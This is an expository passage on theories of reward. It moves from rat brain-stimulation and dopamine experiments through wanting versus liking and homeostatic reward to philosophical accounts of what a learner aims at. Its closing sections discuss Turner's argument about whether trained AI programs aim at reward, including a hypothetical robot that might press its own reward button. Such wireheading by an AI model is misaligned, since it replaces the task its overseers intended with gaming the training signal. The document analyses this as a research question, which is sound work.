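*James Olds* (1999), a biographical memoir from the National Academy of Sciences, describes how this kind of experiment began. Olds, a psychologist, put a rat in an open field and pressed a hand-held button to send quarter-second bursts of current through an electrode in its brain. He noticed that the rat kept going back to the place where it had received the last burst.

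In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, Olds and Milner (1954) tested the effect with a lever. Rats pressed it repeatedly for only a brief electrical pulse to the septal area, a region near the middle of the brain. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the current reinforced pressing about as well as natural rewards do.

The current was therefore a reinforcer, though the experiment could have turned out otherwise. The finding was also a problem for Hull's view that reinforcement happens when a bodily need diminishes, because the current did not feed or warm the rats. Olds later stressed that animals work to turn on brain stimulation as well as to turn off discomfort.

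The only evidence that the current felt good was that the rats pressed the lever. The experiment also did not identify which cells were responsible, since a current excites many kinds at once. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* reports that later experiments disrupted self-stimulation by blocking dopamine, but the drugs acted too slowly and broadly to show what a single burst of dopamine does.

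### Dopamine at a chosen moment

*The Dopamine Prediction Error* describes how optogenetics overcame this limitation. Researchers use a virus to give one type of neuron a light-sensitive protein. They can then switch those neurons on with a laser for as little as a fraction of a second.

Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, used this technique at a moment when rats normally learn nothing. Psychologists call their procedure blocking. A rat first learns that a sound means sugar water. The experimenter then adds a flashing light to the sound, and the same sugar water follows. The rat learns little about the light, because the sound already predicts the sugar. If the sugar has a reward of 1 and the predictions from the two cues add together, then

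error = 1 − (1 from the sound + 0 from the light) = 0.

With no prediction error, the value of the light stays at 0. But if a burst of dopamine acts as an error of 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.5, the light's value should rise to 0.25 after one trial.

Steinberg and colleagues trained rats with the sound for 14 or 15 sessions, and then with the sound and light together for four days. During those four days, the main group received 20 laser flashes over one second whenever they got sugar water. One control group received the same laser flashes but lacked the light-sensitive protein. Another had the protein but received the flashes between trials.

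A day later, the researchers presented the light without the sugar or the laser. The first time it flashed, the main group spent more time at the sugar port than either control group. Averaged over three presentations, the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055), perhaps because the rats were learning that sugar no longer followed the light.

Dopamine also slowed the loss of an existing habit. When the researchers replaced sugar water with plain water, or gave nothing, rats soon visited the port less. Rats that received stimulation at the moment they expected sugar kept visiting for longer, and part of the difference remained the next day, when the laser was off. However, even these rats visited less than before when they were given nothing.

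These results support the claim that dopamine is a reward signal, but the rats might have learned about the light because the stimulation made the sugar itself better. To check, Steinberg and colleagues gave rats sugar water in two flavours, grape and tropical punch, and stimulated dopamine neurons while the rats drank one of them. The rats' preference between the flavours did not change. The stimulation therefore changed what rats learned about a cue without measurably changing how much they preferred the sugar.

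*Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes an experiment in which preferences did change. Monkeys saw one picture before juice and dopamine stimulation, and another before juice alone. Within 20 to 25 repetitions, they had come to prefer the picture that preceded stimulation. Timing may explain why this result differs from the one in rats. A prediction error should add value to whatever came before it, and the monkeys saw the picture before the stimulation, whereas the rats tasted the flavour during it.

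Researchers still dispute whether dopamine gives value to a cue. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which rats received dopamine stimulation while learning that one event followed another. The rats learned what came next, even when it was only another neutral cue, but the cues gained no value of their own. If this is right, Steinberg's rats may have gone to the port because the light made them expect sugar, not because the light had become valuable. An experimenter could test this by making the rats ill after they drink sugar water. If the light only makes them expect sugar, they should then stop going to the port when it comes on.

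### Liking without wanting

Pressing a lever or visiting a port does not show whether a rat enjoys what it gets. Berridge and Robinson traced this difficulty to the usual tests of reward, in which researchers judged how much an animal enjoyed food by whether it chose the food, ate it or worked for it. They assumed that animals want things exactly as much as they like them, so their tests could never show a difference between wanting and liking.

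Berridge and Robinson separated *wanting*, an object's pull on behaviour, from *liking*, the pleasure it brings when the animal gets it. They use both words for brain processes that usually produce conscious desire or pleasure but can occur without them.

To measure liking, researchers put a taste directly into a rat's mouth through an implanted tube, filmed the rat, and studied its reactions in slow motion. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws in response to sweet tastes, and gape and shake their heads in response to bitter ones. Human babies also make different faces at sweet and bitter tastes on the day they are born. The rat doesn't have to choose or approach anything, so this measure of reward is independent of choice.

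Berridge and Robinson used a toxin to destroy dopamine neurons in 28 rats. Rats with severe damage of this kind will starve with food in front of them, so the researchers fed them through a stomach tube. The analysis covered the 12 rats that refused all food until the tests ended, 17 days after surgery. On average these rats had lost 90% of the dopamine in the neostriatum, which is most of the striatum, and 74% in the nucleus accumbens. Three had lost more than 99% in both.

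The 12 rats reacted normally to sugar and to bitter quinine, and stronger sugar produced more tongue movements and paw licks than weaker sugar. Wanting had therefore disappeared while liking remained. Paralysis doesn't fully explain why the rats refused food, because they could still make many of the mouth and paw movements that eating requires.

The forebrain evidently still influenced the dopamine-depleted rats' reactions to taste. Rats make these reactions even after a surgeon has disconnected the forebrain from the brainstem, so the reactions might be simple reflexes, but learning no longer changes them in those rats. In the dopamine-depleted rats, learning did change them. Berridge and Robinson gave eight of these rats a new sweet drink, followed by a chemical that made them ill. After three pairings, their reactions had shifted towards disgust as much as normal rats' reactions had.

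This also shows that rats can learn something about rewards with very little dopamine. That is consistent with Steinberg's results, because extra dopamine can be enough to cause learning even if some learning happens without it. Berridge and Robinson tested whether the rats could learn a new dislike, but not whether they could learn a new like.

Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, a region that helps control appetite, makes rats eat avidly, and rats will usually also work to receive the current. But when Berridge and Elliot Valenstein looked at the rats' reactions to taste, they found no increase in liking, so increased eating alone does not show that the current makes food taste better.

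| Treatment | Eating | Reactions to taste |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying dopamine neurons | Stops | Normal |
| Stimulating the lateral hypothalamus | Increases | No more liking, and possibly more disgust |
| Giving morphine or diazepam, a tranquilliser | Increases | More liking |

Wanting without liking might also explain the volunteers who worked for a dose of morphine they did not report feeling.

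### A cue for disgusting salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether rats could suddenly want something that had always been unpleasant. They trained 12 rats in a chamber with three metal levers, each of which came out of the wall with a different sound. After one lever appeared, a device squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. After another, the rat received sugar water, and nothing followed the third. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

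The researchers then injected the rats with drugs that mimic the effects of a severe sodium shortage, which these rats had never experienced. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any squirts. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared and were sniffing and nibbling it within seconds. They showed no more interest than before in the other two levers. Every time the rats had tasted the strong salt solution, they had found it disgusting.

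The learning rule from the gym example can't explain this by itself. Suppose training had given the salt lever a value of −2. The rule changes a value only after new experience, so the lever should still have had that value when it first reappeared, and the rats should have needed to taste the salt again before they approached. The lever's attraction must therefore have depended on something besides its learned value.

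Robinson and Berridge describe this pull with a formula, which in simplified form is

wanting = r + log κ + γ × V(next),

where r is the reward the rat has learned to associate with the cue and κ represents its present bodily state. In the state in which the rat learned, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so bodily state makes no difference. If r is −2 and nothing further is due, raising κ to 20 makes wanting about −2 + 3 = 1, and the lever becomes attractive.

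The researchers produced the sodium shortage themselves, and the theory implied beforehand that it should make the salt lever more attractive, so they did not have to infer the change in κ from the rats' behaviour. The change also had to be specific to salt, since the sugar lever became no more attractive.

Liking changed too. More than 80% of the rats showed liking reactions while the salt lever was out. When the squirts resumed later that day, the rats showed 40 times as many liking reactions to the salt as on any earlier day. So the experiment separates wanting from learned value, but not from liking. Several days later, once the rats had recovered from the shortage, the lever lost much of its appeal, although they had not tasted the strong solution again.

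Dopamine's role in this change is less clear. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not affect rats' appetite for salt. Dopamine in that region may therefore be necessary for some kinds of wanting but not others.

### When the body's needs change

The rats in the salt experiment had no chance to learn that salt is good during a shortage, so an inborn brain circuit probably makes it good then. Other rewards also depend on the state of the body. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* gives the examples of food, which is more pleasant when we are hungry, and warmth, which is more pleasant when we are cold.

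But animals don't always anticipate these changes. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes compares the salt result with an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers later tested them when they were thirsty but not hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, but rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty pressed the lever much more.

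Byrnes suggests that inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem respond mainly to what the animal expects in the next few seconds. In the salt experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds and the squirt followed at once. The thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to the drink and open a flap. Byrnes argues that with that many steps, the prediction of a drink no longer reaches the inborn circuits, and the rats rely on what they have found valuable in the past.

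Balleine had seen both effects in the same rats. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry still pressed it often when full, but they did not go through the flap where the food used to arrive.

This is a problem for inferring reward from choices. The pressing suggests that the rats still found food rewarding, but their behaviour at the flap suggests that they didn't. We can explain both if the pressing depended on learned value and the behaviour at the flap depended on present appetite, but then no single number for the reward of food explains what the rats did.

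### Reward as a return to balance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward by its effect on the body. An animal has to keep quantities such as its temperature and blood sugar near a *set point*, the ideal level for each. Its *drive* measures how far its body is from these set points:

drive = (|gap 1|ⁿ + |gap 2|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

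reward = drive before − drive after.

Each gap is the distance between a set point and the current level, and m and n control how quickly drive grows as the gaps widen. In the table, n = 4, m = 2, and each mouthful of salt is assumed to supply one unit of sodium.

| Sodium before | Sodium after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units short | 2 units short | 9 | 4 | 5 |
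| 2 units short | 1 unit short | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 unit short | At the set point | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| At the set point | 1 unit too much | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The same mouthful is very rewarding during a severe shortage and unpleasant when the rat has enough sodium. The reward also depends on other needs. If a rat that is 3 units short of sodium is also 3 units too cold, the first mouthful lowers its drive from about 12.7 to 9.8, so the reward is 2.9 instead of 5.

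Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises these rewards also minimises its total deviation from the set points, provided that later rewards and later deviations both count for less. Without this discounting, a detour doesn't change the total reward. If a shortage goes straight from 3 units to zero, the total reward is 9. If it first worsens to 5 units, the rewards are −16 and then 25, which also add up to 9. The same cancellation occurs in reward shaping. With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour's total falls to −16 + 0.9 × 25 = 6.5, so the direct route is better.

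The account can also explain why animals act before a need arises. In one experiment, animals received a cue followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature disappeared. When the cue then came without alcohol, the animals' temperature rose above normal, which suggests that they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin simulated this experiment with a program rewarded for staying near its set point, and the program learned to do the same.

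This definition of reward doesn't mention choice. A researcher could measure the sodium in a rat's blood, calculate how rewarding a salty drink should be, and predict how hard the rat will work for it. But the researcher has to fix the set points and the values of m and n before seeing the rat's choices. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies this approach to dopamine, modelling how the taste of salt and the need for it combine.

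The definition alone doesn't explain why the rats approached the salt lever before tasting the salt. A program that had stored a negative value for the lever would have kept avoiding it. To behave like the rats, the program would have to predict the salt and recalculate what salt would do for its body.

Animals also work for things that bring them no closer to any obvious set point, such as the electric current in Olds and Milner's experiment. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste to estimate how much a food will help the body, and that mistaken estimates could lead to overeating. This is plausible for very tasty food. But the argument is circular again if the only evidence that the rats mistook the current for something useful is that they pressed the lever.

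### Attraction to a rod that gives shocks

Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, made rats seek out an electrified rod that stuck out of the wall of their chamber. Whenever a rat came within two centimetres of the rod, a laser excited neurons in its central amygdala, a region involved in both fear and the pursuit of reward. Control rats, which received the laser light but lacked the light-sensitive protein it needs to excite the neurons, touched the rod once or twice and then kept away. Most also pushed bedding towards it, as rats do with a threat.

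The stimulated rats kept returning to the rod. They received an average of five shocks in a 20-minute session on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. About two-thirds of them nibbled or chewed the rod.

The stimulation did not seem to dull the pain, since these rats flinched at the shocks just as control rats did. In a different chamber, where a tone warned of a shock that the rats could not avoid, the stimulation made them freeze for longer when they heard the tone. A painkiller should have made them freeze for less time. Warlow and colleagues accept that a few rats may have had less feeling in their mouths, which could have prolonged the chewing.

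The attraction required both the laser stimulation and a rod that gave shocks, so the rats were probably not just coming for the laser and putting up with the shocks. A similar rod without electricity did not attract rats, even with the laser. When rats could get the laser by touching a metal spout, only 7 of 29 worked for it, and those 7 were no more attracted to the shock rod than the others.

Warlow and colleagues conclude that the rats wanted the rod without liking it. The claim that they wanted it would be circular if the only evidence were their visits to the rod, so the researchers also tested for wanting in other ways. When they put a large block in front of the rod, all five rats they tested climbed over it, about five times each in 15 minutes. In a new chamber with no rod, rats poked their noses into a hole to hear a sound that had accompanied the rod. They poked more than three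 times as often for this sound as for one from their home cage. Meehl's Martian used a similar method when it tried the sunflower seeds on new tasks.

The evidence that the rats did not like the rod is less direct because it comes from flinching and freezing rather than reactions to a taste. Whether the rod was a reinforcer depended on the laser. The shocks alone drove control rats away, and the laser alone seldom reinforced anything, but together they brought rats back. When the researchers turned the laser off, seven of eight rats touched the rod less than half as often as before.

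The rats may not have wanted the shocks themselves. They sniffed closely at the rod but sometimes seemed to hold back a paw to avoid touching it. In a follow-up, *Wanting what hurts*, stimulating only neurons with the D1 dopamine receptor produced the attraction, but stimulating the other types of neurons the researchers tested did not.

Warlow and colleagues also directed rats towards ordinary rewards. They let rats choose between sugar and cocaine, and paired the laser with one of the two. The rats chose the laser-paired reward 87% of the time, while control rats chose the two about equally often. The researchers had thus decided which rats would choose which reward, and earlier work had found that this kind of stimulation makes rats pursue sugar more without increasing their liking reactions to it. Someone who saw only the choices might conclude that some rats found sugar more rewarding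 and others cocaine.

### Three claims about the gym

Someone who says the gym was more rewarding than bed could therefore be making any of three claims. Each can be tested without using this morning's choice as evidence.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Going to the gym is a stronger reinforcer than staying in bed | After a month in which a friend insists on the gym some mornings and on bed on others, the person left alone is no more likely to go than before |
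| The person wanted the gym more | Just before choosing, they would put more effort into getting another hour in bed than into getting a gym session |
| The person liked the gym more | They rate the hour at the gym as less pleasant than an hour in bed, and look less happy during it |

Any one of these claims could be true while the other two are false. A man might feel drawn to the gym every morning, dislike every minute of it, and become no more likely to go. Calling the gym "more rewarding" would then be misleading unless the speaker said which claim they meant.

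Wanting, liking and learning often go together, because animals usually come to want what they have enjoyed. A single number may therefore predict many ordinary choices well, and the brain may still compare options on a common scale when choosing an action. But the experiments do not establish that the quantity on that scale also makes an experience pleasant or strengthens behaviour.

Combining wanting, liking and learning into a single measure of reward requires deciding how much weight to give each. If we choose the weights so that whatever the person did always gets the highest total, that total is just utility inferred from choices.

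## Whether the reward signal is what the system aims at

Even if researchers have found the signal that teaches an animal, and can raise or lower it as they like, they still don't know whether the animal is trying to get that signal. For example, a father might give his daughter a sweet whenever she puts her toys away. She may learn to tidy up for the sweets, or to like a tidy room. He can't tell which until he runs out of sweets or leaves the bag where she can reach it.

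An *optimisation target* is what a system's choices are organised to bring about. Reward might have trained Alexander to go to the gym without being his target when he goes. Someone who says that he went because it was more rewarding usually assumes that reward is his target.

### One number with two jobs

In the learning rule for the gym example, the reward r changes the learner's estimates and is also what the learner tries to maximize. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) asks whether anything in people could play both roles, and calls this the puzzle of reward.

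Reward has to be simple enough for inborn circuits to produce if it is to teach. A baby's brain, for example, must register that milk is good before the baby knows anything about nutrition. But if reward is also what people are trying to achieve, it has to include things like scientific truth and the welfare of their children, and it is hard to see how a circuit that exists at birth could detect a true theory.

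### Signals that people are born with

*Nativism* starts from reward's role in teaching. On this view, reward is the signal that a few kinds of stimulus, such as high-calorie food, sex and injury, trigger from birth. Everything else, such as a $20 note or a sound that comes before cheese, gets its value by predicting those signals.

This view is unlikely to be circular. A researcher could draw up the list of stimuli by studying infants and other animals, then predict adults' choices from how reliably each option leads to something on the list. But adults don't seem to choose that way.

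De Font-Reaulx objects that nativism turns science and love into mere means to innate signals. This may show only that nativism is unflattering, but the theory also has a consequence we can check. People usually abandon a means when it stops serving its end. Someone who visits a café only for the wifi will leave when the wifi fails. So if nativism is right, a mother who expects only exhaustion from her sick child should lose interest in the child. If she doesn't, a nativist could reasonably add parental affection to the list of innate signals, since many animals care for their young. But if nativists add a signal for every pursuit people turn out to have, their theory no longer predicts anything. Alternatively, the mother's attachment may have outlasted the signals that taught it. Then the signals explain how she came to care, but she isn't aiming at them now.

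De Font-Reaulx's other objection is that someone who wanted only the signal would do best to produce it directly, for example by pressing a button wired to the brain. Researchers call this *wireheading*. Olds and Milner's rats did something like it, and people who scroll on their phones for hours may be doing a mild version. De Font-Reaulx points out that we regard such scrolling as pathological and can resist it when we reflect. Our disapproval proves little, because people can be ashamed of what they want most, but our ability to resist is better evidence that we also want something besides the signal.

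Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Reward Function Design*, gives a stronger case. Many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Some alcoholics change their own reward signals to suit what they already want by taking disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. A nativist can reply that addiction makes people miserable, so refusing the drug may bring more reward in the long run. To rule this out, we would have to offer people a drug with a guaranteed supply and no ill effects. Most people say they would refuse to enter an imaginary machine that simulates a perfect life, but a hypothetical refusal is weaker evidence than a real one.

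### Goals that people acquire

Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, extend the homeostatic account, in which reward is a return towards a set point. They suggest that people learn new set points, or goals, for things like financial security, moral worth and professional status. On this account, an action is rewarding to the extent that it brings the person closer to these goals.

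A student who has decided to become a lawyer moves closer to her goal by studying tonight, so studying is rewarding even though law school is years away. Juechems and Summerfield think this account is more realistic than one in which she searches every possible career for the most rewarding future.

There is evidence that taxi drivers tend to stop once they have earned a certain amount, even on busy days. Someone trying to earn as much as possible per hour would work longer on busy days and go home early on slow ones. A researcher could ask drivers each morning how much they hope to earn, then see whether those who name larger sums work longer on equally busy days. This would avoid inferring a driver's goal from when he stops.

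In an experiment by Juechems and colleagues, people ran a virtual zoo and repeatedly chose between some lions and some elephants. Their pay depended on the number of whichever animal they had fewer of. They tended to choose the scarcer animal, and activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, tracked how much each choice evened out the numbers. Juechems and Summerfield call this preliminary evidence and note that both animals were ultimately converted into money. This is a serious limitation, because someone who cared only about money would also have favored the scarcer animal. For a person with two lions and six elephants, three more lions would raise their pay from two units to five, while three more elephants would add nothing.

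A gambling experiment avoids this problem. The best strategy was to pick the better gamble each time and ignore past winnings. But activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex followed how much people had won so far in each series of gambles, although the experimenters neither displayed the total nor paid anyone to remember it. So the brain seems to track accumulated winnings even when they don't affect the best choice. This doesn't show that people were trying to reach a particular total.

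Juechems and Summerfield accept that goals don't explain all behavior. People buy shoes on impulse and take another bite of dessert when they are full, and animals keep eating after an experimenter has put food directly into their stomachs.

One of De Font-Reaulx's two objections to making acquired goals the reward is that a goal like proving a mathematical conjecture works very differently from a signal like the taste of sugar. Sugar can change what a baby wants without the baby understanding anything, but a mathematician has to recognise a proof before it can satisfy her.

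The other objection is that people have to learn their goals, and learning requires some measure of success. If the student chose law because it seemed better than medicine, she already had a standard of what was better. If that standard was another acquired goal, such as being respected, we can ask where she got that one. She might have copied her mother without comparing careers, which would end the regress, but copying doesn't explain why people often drop a goal that is going badly and keep one that is going well.

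### A rule for choosing goals

In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) proposes another way to stop the regress. A designer normally gives a program an objective that doesn't depend on the program itself. For example, a chess program gets a point for winning, however good it already is. A *subjective function* is an objective that depends on features of the learner, such as what it currently expects, and the learner uses it to choose its own goals.

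Gershman's learner works on two levels. On the lower level it pursues a goal, with a reward of 1 in the goal state and 0 everywhere else. On the upper level it picks the goal that promises the highest *expected prediction error*, which is the sum of the prediction errors it will meet along the way, with later ones counting for less. When we add up these errors, the intermediate predictions cancel, as the potentials did in reward shaping. This leaves

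expected prediction error = actual value of pursuing the goal − value the learner now predicts.

The table applies this to a climber, with invented numbers.

| Goal | Actual value | Predicted value | Expected prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A route she has often climbed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A harder route within her reach | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| A route far beyond her | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The climber should choose the harder route. As she improves, her prediction will catch up with her ability, the route will stop attracting her, and she will look for another. If she chose the goal with the highest value, she would climb the familiar route forever. She also can't cheat by deciding that everything is rewarding, because she would then predict reward everywhere and the errors would disappear.

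It is less clear how the climber could tell that the harder route is worth 0.6 while predicting 0.2. If she can tell, her prediction should already be 0.6. Gershman's formula holds only if the predictions stay fixed, or change slowly, while the learner adds up the errors. The upper level also has to anticipate which goals will bring pleasant surprises. The climber might do this by noticing that she usually does better than she expects on routes just above her standard.

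Gershman applies the idea to an experiment in which pigeons chose between two options. One always produced food. The other produced food half the time, and a green or red light signalled in advance whether food was coming. The pigeons preferred the second option although it halved their food, but only when the colours predicted it. Gershman suggests that they expected too little food, so news about it tended to be a pleasant surprise. By contrast, people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, often avoid genetic testing. If they are too optimistic, the results will tend to be worse than they expect.

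This explanation becomes circular if we call anyone who seeks information a pessimist and anyone who avoids it an optimist. Gershman has some separate evidence for each case. People at risk of Huntington's tend to underestimate their risk. The pigeons' preference appears mainly when there is a long delay between the light and the food, which should make the amount of food harder to judge. A more direct test would be to ask people how well they expect to do at several puzzles, measure how well they do, and check whether they choose to practise the puzzles with the largest gap between expected and actual performance.

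If Gershman is right, people can acquire any number of goals, but not the preference for pleasant surprises that determines which goals they adopt. That preference would be an innate target after all, though a more flexible one than food or sex.

### Signals as evidence

De Font-Reaulx proposes that the system learns from innate reward signals but aims at something else, a hidden quantity he calls *basic value*. The signals provide evidence about that quantity. He compares them to the signals that the eye sends to the brain, which change a person's estimate of how far away a wall is, even though the estimate is about the wall and not the eye.

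On this account, wireheading makes no sense. An artificial reward signal is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and a person who knows where it came from can ignore it. The account also explains how people can change what they want by thinking. A man who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even though he has had no new experience of doughnuts.

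A learner could use the same learning rule as in the gym example, with the signal o in place of the reward r. De Font-Reaulx points out that the estimates will settle at the correct values if the signal equals the basic value on average in every situation. The signal may be wrong every time, as long as the errors cancel out. The result also requires the learner to keep a separate estimate for each situation and to go on experiencing all of them.

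The learner fails if the signal is consistently wrong in one direction. In de Font-Reaulx's example, the target is healthy eating and the signal is sugar. The table adds invented numbers for two foods, with no further reward after either.

| Food | Basic value | Signal on four occasions | Estimate settles near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 2 | 1, 3, 3, 1 | 2 |
| Cake | −1 | 3, 2, 4, 3 | 3 |

Eating more cake will never correct the learner's estimate for cake. The learner would need other evidence, such as feeling ill afterwards, and a reason to trust that evidence more than the taste.

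In the comments on *Reward Function Design*, de Font-Reaulx raised the distinction between target and evidence with Byrnes, who found it confusing. Byrnes takes the reward function to be whatever occupies a particular slot in a program, and treats how the trained program relates to it as a separate question for computer scientists. Byrnes asked for an example of each kind of program. De Font-Reaulx said that in the standard learning rule, reward is both target and evidence. He knew of no well-known program that was a good example of the two being separate, though he thought researchers could adapt some existing ones.

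Byrnes was right to ask, because a program that follows the rule above does the same arithmetic whether we call o its target or evidence about its target. The distinction matters only for a learner that can doubt the signal. People can, as the man with the doughnut shows, so the distinction may well apply to them.

### Whether the hidden quantity restores the circle

De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a single quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. If we instead inferred it from choices, and said that a woman who goes to the gym must have expected more basic value there than in bed, we would only be giving utility another name. De Font-Reaulx imagines a man called Kurt, whose target is holiness, and says we can explain everything Kurt does even if nothing in the world is holy.

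This weakens the comparison with distance. An estimate of distance is wrong if the wall is nearer than it looks. But if there is no such thing as holiness, nothing makes Kurt's estimates right or wrong, and his reward signals are not evidence of anything. The convergence result can't show that the signal estimates a basic value, because it assumes that one exists and that the signal is right about it on average. Cake had a basic value of −1 in the table only because the example stipulated it. If a real man eats cake every day, that is consistent both with his misjudging its basic value and with cake having a high basic value for him.

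De Font-Reaulx's account does make a testable claim about how people treat their own reward signals. Suppose Kurt feels deep peace whenever he prays at a certain shrine, then discovers that the caretaker has been putting a sedative in his tea. If he took the peace as evidence of holiness, the shrine should lose its appeal. If he was after the peace itself, he should still want the drugged tea. The test is fair only if we find out beforehand what Kurt regards as a sign of holiness, for example by asking him.

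De Font-Reaulx also makes the riskier claim that every motive aims at an accurate estimate of expected basic value. The rats that kept pressing a lever for food when they were full, but didn't go to collect it, seem to be a counterexample, since no single value for the food fits both actions. A defender could give pressing and collecting separate basic values, but that freedom would let them fit the theory to any behaviour.

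### Circuits that keep or discard a plan

Byrnes's explanation of Alexander's trip to the gym relies on a theory of how the brain judges plans. In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, Byrnes (2023) uses *valence* for a signal that controls which thoughts survive. This signal need not feel good or bad, whereas Carruthers uses the word for the good or bad aspect of a feeling.

In this theory, one part of the brain generates a thought, such as "I could open the window". Another part, which has learned from past rewards, guesses how good the thought is. Hardwired circuits in the brainstem and hypothalamus combine this guess with what they detect directly, such as pain or hunger, and set the thought's valence. If the valence is positive, the thought stays, and any movement it calls for probably follows. If it is negative, the brain drops the thought and generates another, partly at random. Byrnes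 compares this to a bacterium that swims straight ahead while conditions are good and otherwise tumbles in a new direction.

On Byrnes's theory, the hardwired circuits often have little direct information about whether a plan is good. For example, a woman who feels cold walks upstairs to get a sweater. For half a minute she is no warmer, and climbing stairs isn't enjoyable. She keeps going because the circuits rely on a learned guess that getting a sweater is a good plan. The guess determines whether she pursues the plan, and the reward signal corrects the guess later. This is how someone can refuse an addictive drug that would produce a strong reward signal. Reward therefore shapes people's desires, which need not include a desire for reward itself.

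Valence also belongs to thoughts, not actions. For the same person on the same morning, the thought "I will keep my New Year's resolution by going to the gym" may have positive valence while "I will go to the loud, cold, smelly gym" has negative valence, so going to the gym has no valence of its own.

Byrnes writes that "we do things exactly when they're positive-valence" should feel "almost tautological". He says anyone who thinks of an exception is using "valence" differently, because something must have motivated the action, even if only the idea of getting the task over with. So no action could count against the claim. But Byrnes also says that valence is a single real signal that particular neurons carry, and he accepts that someone might deny that such a signal exists. This second claim could be false if, for example, several circuits could each start an action without sharing a signal.

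To justify the inference about Alexander, researchers would have to find the signal in situations unrelated to the gym. Byrnes mentions someone solving an equation who considers subtracting 3 from both sides, sees that it won't help, and drops the idea. The activity of the same neurons should differ between ideas people keep and ideas they drop, whether about equations, windows or sweaters. Artificially raising that activity should make people keep plans they would otherwise have dropped. Researchers could then record these neurons in Alexander and check whether their activity was high just before he got out of bed. Asking him the night before wouldn't be enough, because Byrnes distinguishes the valence people imagine a thought will have from the valence it has when it comes.

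Such a recording would show that some thought about the gym had positive valence. Byrnes concluded more specifically that the thought of *having exercised* made up for the discomfort. To test this, researchers would have to change what Alexander thinks about, which they could do by having him listen, on randomly chosen mornings, to a podcast that leaves him little attention for how he will feel afterwards. If he goes to the gym as often on those mornings as on others, the thought of having exercised probably isn't why he goes.

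Byrnes also inferred that this thought was much more attractive than the thought of having stayed at home, but his own theory doesn't guarantee that. Suppose the thought of the gym has a valence of 1 and the thought of bed a valence of 3. If the thought of the gym comes first, a valence of 1 may be enough to get Alexander out of the door before he thinks of bed. The inference holds only if Alexander had both thoughts and acted on the one with the higher valence, which would also need to be measured.

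### What a trained program is after

Researchers can read a program's reward function instead of inferring what the reward is, so they can ask directly whether the program aims at it. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that trained programs generally won't aim at reward.

Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, and those computations are about rubbish and bins. If the robot later works out what the button does, Turner sees no reason why it would press the button itself, because training has never strengthened any plan to do so. The robot could also foresee that pressing the button would train it to keep pressing it and stop collecting rubbish.

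Turner rejects the objection that training should produce programs that aim at reward because it selects programs that get a lot of it. By the same reasoning, evolution should have produced people who aim to pass on their genes, yet people use contraception. Training also selects for everything that always accompanies reward. If a program is rewarded for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours "reach the red object" as strongly as "get reward".

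Turner's test separates things that went together in training. He calls a system a *reward optimiser* if it reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. The robot would have to prefer a button press and rubbish on the floor to a clean floor and no button press. The test relies on choice, but it isn't circular, because the designer has defined reward in advance. It also doesn't require finding a representation of reward inside the program. Turner suspects that people would partly fail the test. He thinks most people, offered pizza without the pleasure or the pleasure without pizza, would take the pleasure unless they were very hungry.

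Some textbooks state that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the most reward, and mathematicians have proved this for certain methods. Turner points out that these proofs assume very thorough exploration. If the proofs applied to people, everyone would eventually travel to the other side of the world to take a drug that was rewarding enough. A real robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. De Font-Reaulx's convergence result depends on the same kind of assumption, so it doesn't show that real people's estimates are correct.

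### Programs that plan

Turner added in 2023 that the essay concerns *model-free policy gradient* methods. These adjust the policy directly, without using a model of the world to predict what actions will lead to. In the simplest case,

change in policy = η × reward × (the adjustment that most increases the chance of the action just taken).

Reward appears here only as a multiplier. The program doesn't have to predict it, and may never receive it as an input.

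Critics replied that other programs do use reward to choose. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, looks ahead and favours the moves that lead to the highest estimated chance of winning, and it is rewarded for winning. Turner accepts that a program could be an explicit reward maximiser, but doubts that training produces one in practice. The example of AlphaGo can't settle the matter, because within a game it can't get the reward without winning.

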